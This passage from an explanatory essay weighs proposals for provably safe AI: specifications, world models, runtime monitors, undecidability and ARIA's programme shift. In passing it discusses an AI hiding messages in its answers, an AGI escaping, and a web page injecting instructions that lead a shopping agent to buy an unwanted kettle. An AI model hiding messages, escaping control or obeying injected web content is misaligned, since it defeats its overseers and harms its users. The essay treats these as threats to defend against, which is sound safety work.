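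Ammann agrees that chatbots are a poor fit for the approach, since natural language is too open-ended. The approach suits electricity grids and supply chains better, because scientists understand them well and engineers can list the states the system must not enter. The specification can also be stricter than necessary, which makes it easier to write.

In a comment on Ammann's reply, a critic who attended the workshop where the framework paper originated complains that advocates defend the framework's feasibility by talking about closed, well-understood domains, but defend its importance by talking about the dangers of general AI. Ammann answers that narrow applications could still secure software and infrastructure, which would limit the damage a rogue AI could do. That would be a real benefit, but it is a different and considerably narrower aim than bounding the harm that a general AI system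 does.

The dispute over DNA machines shows that the choice of specification can affect both how feasible a proof is and what it guarantees. Tegmark and Omohundro wrote that such machines would not operate without a proof of safety. Dickson took this to require a proof that each DNA sequence is harmless, which would be far beyond current biology. Omohundro has since explained, in another comment on Ammann's reply, that a biosafety board would list the permitted sequences, and the proof would show only that the machine makes nothing else. This is much more feasible, but it makes the guarantee a boundary property. The board would still have to judge whether the listed sequences are harmless.

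Ammann also proposes a way to stop an AI from hiding messages in its answers or using them to manipulate people. If the specification allows exactly one correct answer, the AI can only give that answer or decline, so its choice conveys at most one bit. This could work for a question such as "What is the lowest possible cost of these deliveries?" But most useful tasks have many acceptable answers. A choice among 1,024 answers can carry about ten bits, and an email has far more possible wordings. Ammann suggests limiting the amount of choice where a unique answer is impractical.

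### Making the world model accurate enough

Dickson's main objection is that proofs apply to symbols and not to the physical world. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, its engineers used a formal tool to look for design errors in the landing system's electronics, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. Dickson cites an analysis in which software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk of failure in Mars missions. Biology is even harder, since a leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells.

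Dickson also says that most advocates expect proofs to guarantee a failure rate of zero. Agustin Martinez Suñe replies that the specification can allow a small probability of harm. ARIA's formula does allow one. Dickson's description fits Tegmark and Omohundro better, since they write about ensuring that an AGI "never lies, never escapes and never invents bioweapons".

The most important reply is that a world model can be imprecise as long as it is sound, meaning that it includes everything that could happen. For example, engineers can show that a machine won't overheat by showing that it stays below 50 degrees, without predicting its exact temperature. Ammann applies this idea to viruses. Scientists could show that a virus can't infect people by checking that none of its proteins can get it through the surface of a human cell, rather than by simulating a whole body. This test would also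 reject some useful gene therapies, but that may be acceptable.

Ammann admits that the full plan is too hard for now. Hatfield-Dodds calls the biology that such proposals require "wildly past the state of the art", partly because scientists don't know what much of the RNA in the human body does.

A sound model is also useless if it is too broad. Suppose the builder of the payment agent doesn't know how common fake shops are and allows for any share up to 100%. The model must include the true share, but the bound on the chance of paying a fake shop rises from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 200, and the agent no longer meets the specification. If the builder instead assumes a maximum of 1% and the true share is 4%, the proof succeeds but the real risk can be 1 in 5,000, twice what the specification allows. The critic from the workshop thinks it absurd to expect models of the real world that are both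 sound and narrow enough to be useful.

The builder can't tell from the proof which of these situations applies. Evidence for the 1% has to come from measurements, which may become outdated if fraudsters respond to the agent by setting up more fake shops. Dalrymple and colleagues expect powerful AI to create unfamiliar situations, so old data may be a poor guide. They propose including the model's unreliability in the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system that satisfies the specification in the model for *n* steps will satisfy it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.001, this lower bound is about 99% for ten steps but only 37% for a thousand. Somebody still has to justify the value of ε with evidence from outside the proof.

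A runtime monitor can compare the world model with what happens and switch to a backup when the two differ. This seems useful even with a real guarantee, because the guarantee depends on the model and the monitor checks the model, though the same critic argues that a real guarantee would make the monitor pointless. The monitor helps only if the difference shows up before the harm. A sudden rise in fake shops might become visible after a few complaints, but the first sign that a model of a virus was wrong could be an outbreak.

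Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that any plan for safe AI relies on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit, so that others can criticise them. This is a good reason to write the model down, but it doesn't make the model accurate. They further argue that an AI could pose a serious danger only if it could carry out complicated plans reliably, in which case accurate world models must be possible. This doesn't follow, because an AI needs only one harmful plan that works, while the world model has to cover every plan the AI might try.

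Even if the model is perfect, a proof applies only to machines that match it. Dickson points out that a buyer can't easily tell whether a DNA machine matches the one in the proof, or whether a chatbot reached over the internet is the verified one. Tegmark and Omohundro want hardware that erases its secret keys when it detects tampering. That could help with the DNA machine, but only if the buyer trusts the factory that made it.

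### Finding the proofs

In 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro wrote that AI couldn't yet verify code as well as their plan required, but they hoped it soon would. Dickson accepted that AI would probably help to find proofs. But he expected that only superintelligence, if any AI, would help much with the approach as a whole, because AI had shown little sign that it could build the necessary models.

Anthropic and Theorem's project showed that the optimists have been right about proofs, but it dealt with ordinary programs. A neural network that controls a power grid is a different problem. In the revised thesis for ARIA's programme, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), Ammann says that it may not be feasible to prove directly that such a network keeps the grid stable. An AI could instead look for a certificate, a compact mathematical object whose existence implies the property. The classic example is a Lyapunov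 function, a quantity that keeps falling as a system settles into a stable state, like the falling sum used to prove that Euclid's method stops. Finding such a function can be very hard, but checking it is much easier.

Tegmark and Omohundro would avoid the problem by replacing the network with code. The talk *Provably Safe AI* describes an automated tool that examined a network trained to add numbers and wrote a Python program that used the same method, which led to a proof in Dafny that the program adds any numbers correctly. The talk calls this a toy example. Most tasks that need a large network lack the exact definition that addition has.

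### What undecidability limits

Some sceptics argue that the whole project is mathematically impossible. They often cite Rice's theorem (1953), which states that if some programs have a behavioural property and others lack it, no procedure can correctly determine for every possible program whether it has that property.

The spending limit shows why. For any program *Q* that makes no payments, one can write a new program that runs *Q* and then pays 101 euros if *Q* finishes. The new program exceeds the limit exactly when *Q* finishes. A procedure that could check every program against the limit could therefore also determine whether any given program finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that.

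The theorem doesn't rule out proofs about particular programs. If the builder puts the verified payment software between the new program and the bank, the payment software will refuse to pay the 101 euros. The combined system then stays within the limit whether or not *Q* finishes, so the proof doesn't depend on the answer to that question. Engineers can design a system that they can prove safe without having a method that works for every program.

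Rice's theorem rules out a checker that accepts every safe program, rejects every unsafe one and always finishes. A proof checker finishes and rejects unsafe programs, but it also rejects safe programs submitted without a proof. The builder therefore has to supply the proof, and a regulator can't expect a tool to give a correct verdict on every AI system that companies submit.

The theorem concerns programs with unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of states, so an exhaustive search could in principle settle any such question about it, but even one kilobyte of memory has about 10²⁴⁶⁶ possible states, far too many to search. One pass through a trained neural network is also a finite calculation. The obstacles there are the amount of computation a proof requires and the lack of a specification.

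*On Controllability of AI* (2020) goes further than the theorem and asserts that even if somebody built a safe system, proving it safe would be impossible. It quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who doubts that a proof based on current physics would remain relevant after physicists revised their theories. His objection is to the world model and is not a result about computation. The paper also quotes the view that proving anything non-trivial about an extremely complex system is most likely impossible. Moon and Varshney's containment proofs are a counterexample, since they establish useful limits on agents that contain large language models.

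Tegmark and Omohundro use a different theorem to argue in the opposite direction. Gödel's completeness theorem states that anything true in every situation a set of axioms allows can be proved from those axioms. Because computers have finitely many states, Tegmark and Omohundro conclude that any safety property without a proof can be violated, and that a powerful AI may well find out how.

This is correct for a computer that the axioms describe completely, although the shortest proof may be too long for anyone to find. In the outside world, the lack of a proof shows only that the axioms allow a violation. If the axioms don't rule out the bank taking the same amount twice, nobody can prove that the user loses at most 100 euros, even if the real bank never does this.

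### Attacks that nobody listed

Some guarantees against attackers need only a small world model. Security engineers usually try to think of every way into a system, but an attacker needs only one they missed. A proof of full functional correctness, which shows that a program does exactly what it should for every input, avoids this problem.

Suppose a strangely worded payment reference could make the payment software run an attacker's code. The attacker could then make it transfer 101 euros, which the specification forbids. Since the proof covers every input, no such reference can exist. The engineers never had to mention code injection, and the proof also covers methods of injection that nobody has invented yet. Even an incomplete specification excludes a total takeover if it forbids at least one thing that the attacker could then make the program do.

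Ammann cites practical evidence for this from HACMS, a US defence research programme in which verified components such as seL4 withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a helicopter that carries people.

The argument depends on several assumptions:

- **The attack makes the program break its specification.** An attacker who can only read the program's memory may steal a password without changing any output. Secrecy needs its own requirement.
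- **The model of the machine includes the attacker's route.** Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical weaknesses in the hardware.
- **The attacker wants something that the specification forbids.** A web page might persuade the agent's language model to buy a 60-euro kettle from an approved shop. The user doesn't want the kettle, but the payment software has worked correctly.

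Nobody has a functional specification for a language model's outputs, so the argument applies to the ordinary code around the model but not to the model itself.

### ARIA's change of course

ARIA originally hoped to show that gatekeepers work and to build an international consensus on using powerful AI only inside them. In November 2025, it cancelled plans for a dedicated team to develop AI with the skills that gatekeepers need. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general-purpose models were improving so quickly that they would probably gain many of these skills anyway. ARIA moved the team's £18 million to tools for modelling and proof. Ammann, who now directs the programme, wrote in May 2026 that timely agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

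The programme now focuses first on cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control. Such a firewall could be very valuable, but it is ordinary software that filters messages, so its success would not show that anyone can bound the harm done by an AI that runs a grid. ARIA wants to move on to energy, transport and medical devices as the tools improve, though the programme is due to end in late 2027.

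Researchers outside the programme are also cautious about what current methods can assure. More than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore in April 2025 to agree on priorities for AI safety research. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue et al., 2025) concludes that the science of building trustworthy AI does not yet cover all the risks, and lists quantitative risk assessment as an important open problem. It recommends several layers of protection, including monitoring after deployment. Tegmark helped to write the document and Dalrymple contributed to it, so this caution is not limited to opponents of formal guarantees.

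The document also distinguishes verification, which is checking whether a system meets its specification, from validation, which is checking whether the specification and the system meet people's needs. Making proofs easier to produce mainly helps with verification. It can also help indirectly with validation, because drafters who get a proof or a counterexample within an hour can try many versions of a specification and see what each one allows. They can also cover a wider range of environments, even though this usually makes a proof harder.

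Like Tolmach and Klaus, Ammann expects the specifications and assumptions to need the most careful human review. AI can help draft world models too, but they are harder to check than models of software, because nobody can rerun an event like an epidemic, the way they can rerun a program, to find out whether the model left something out.
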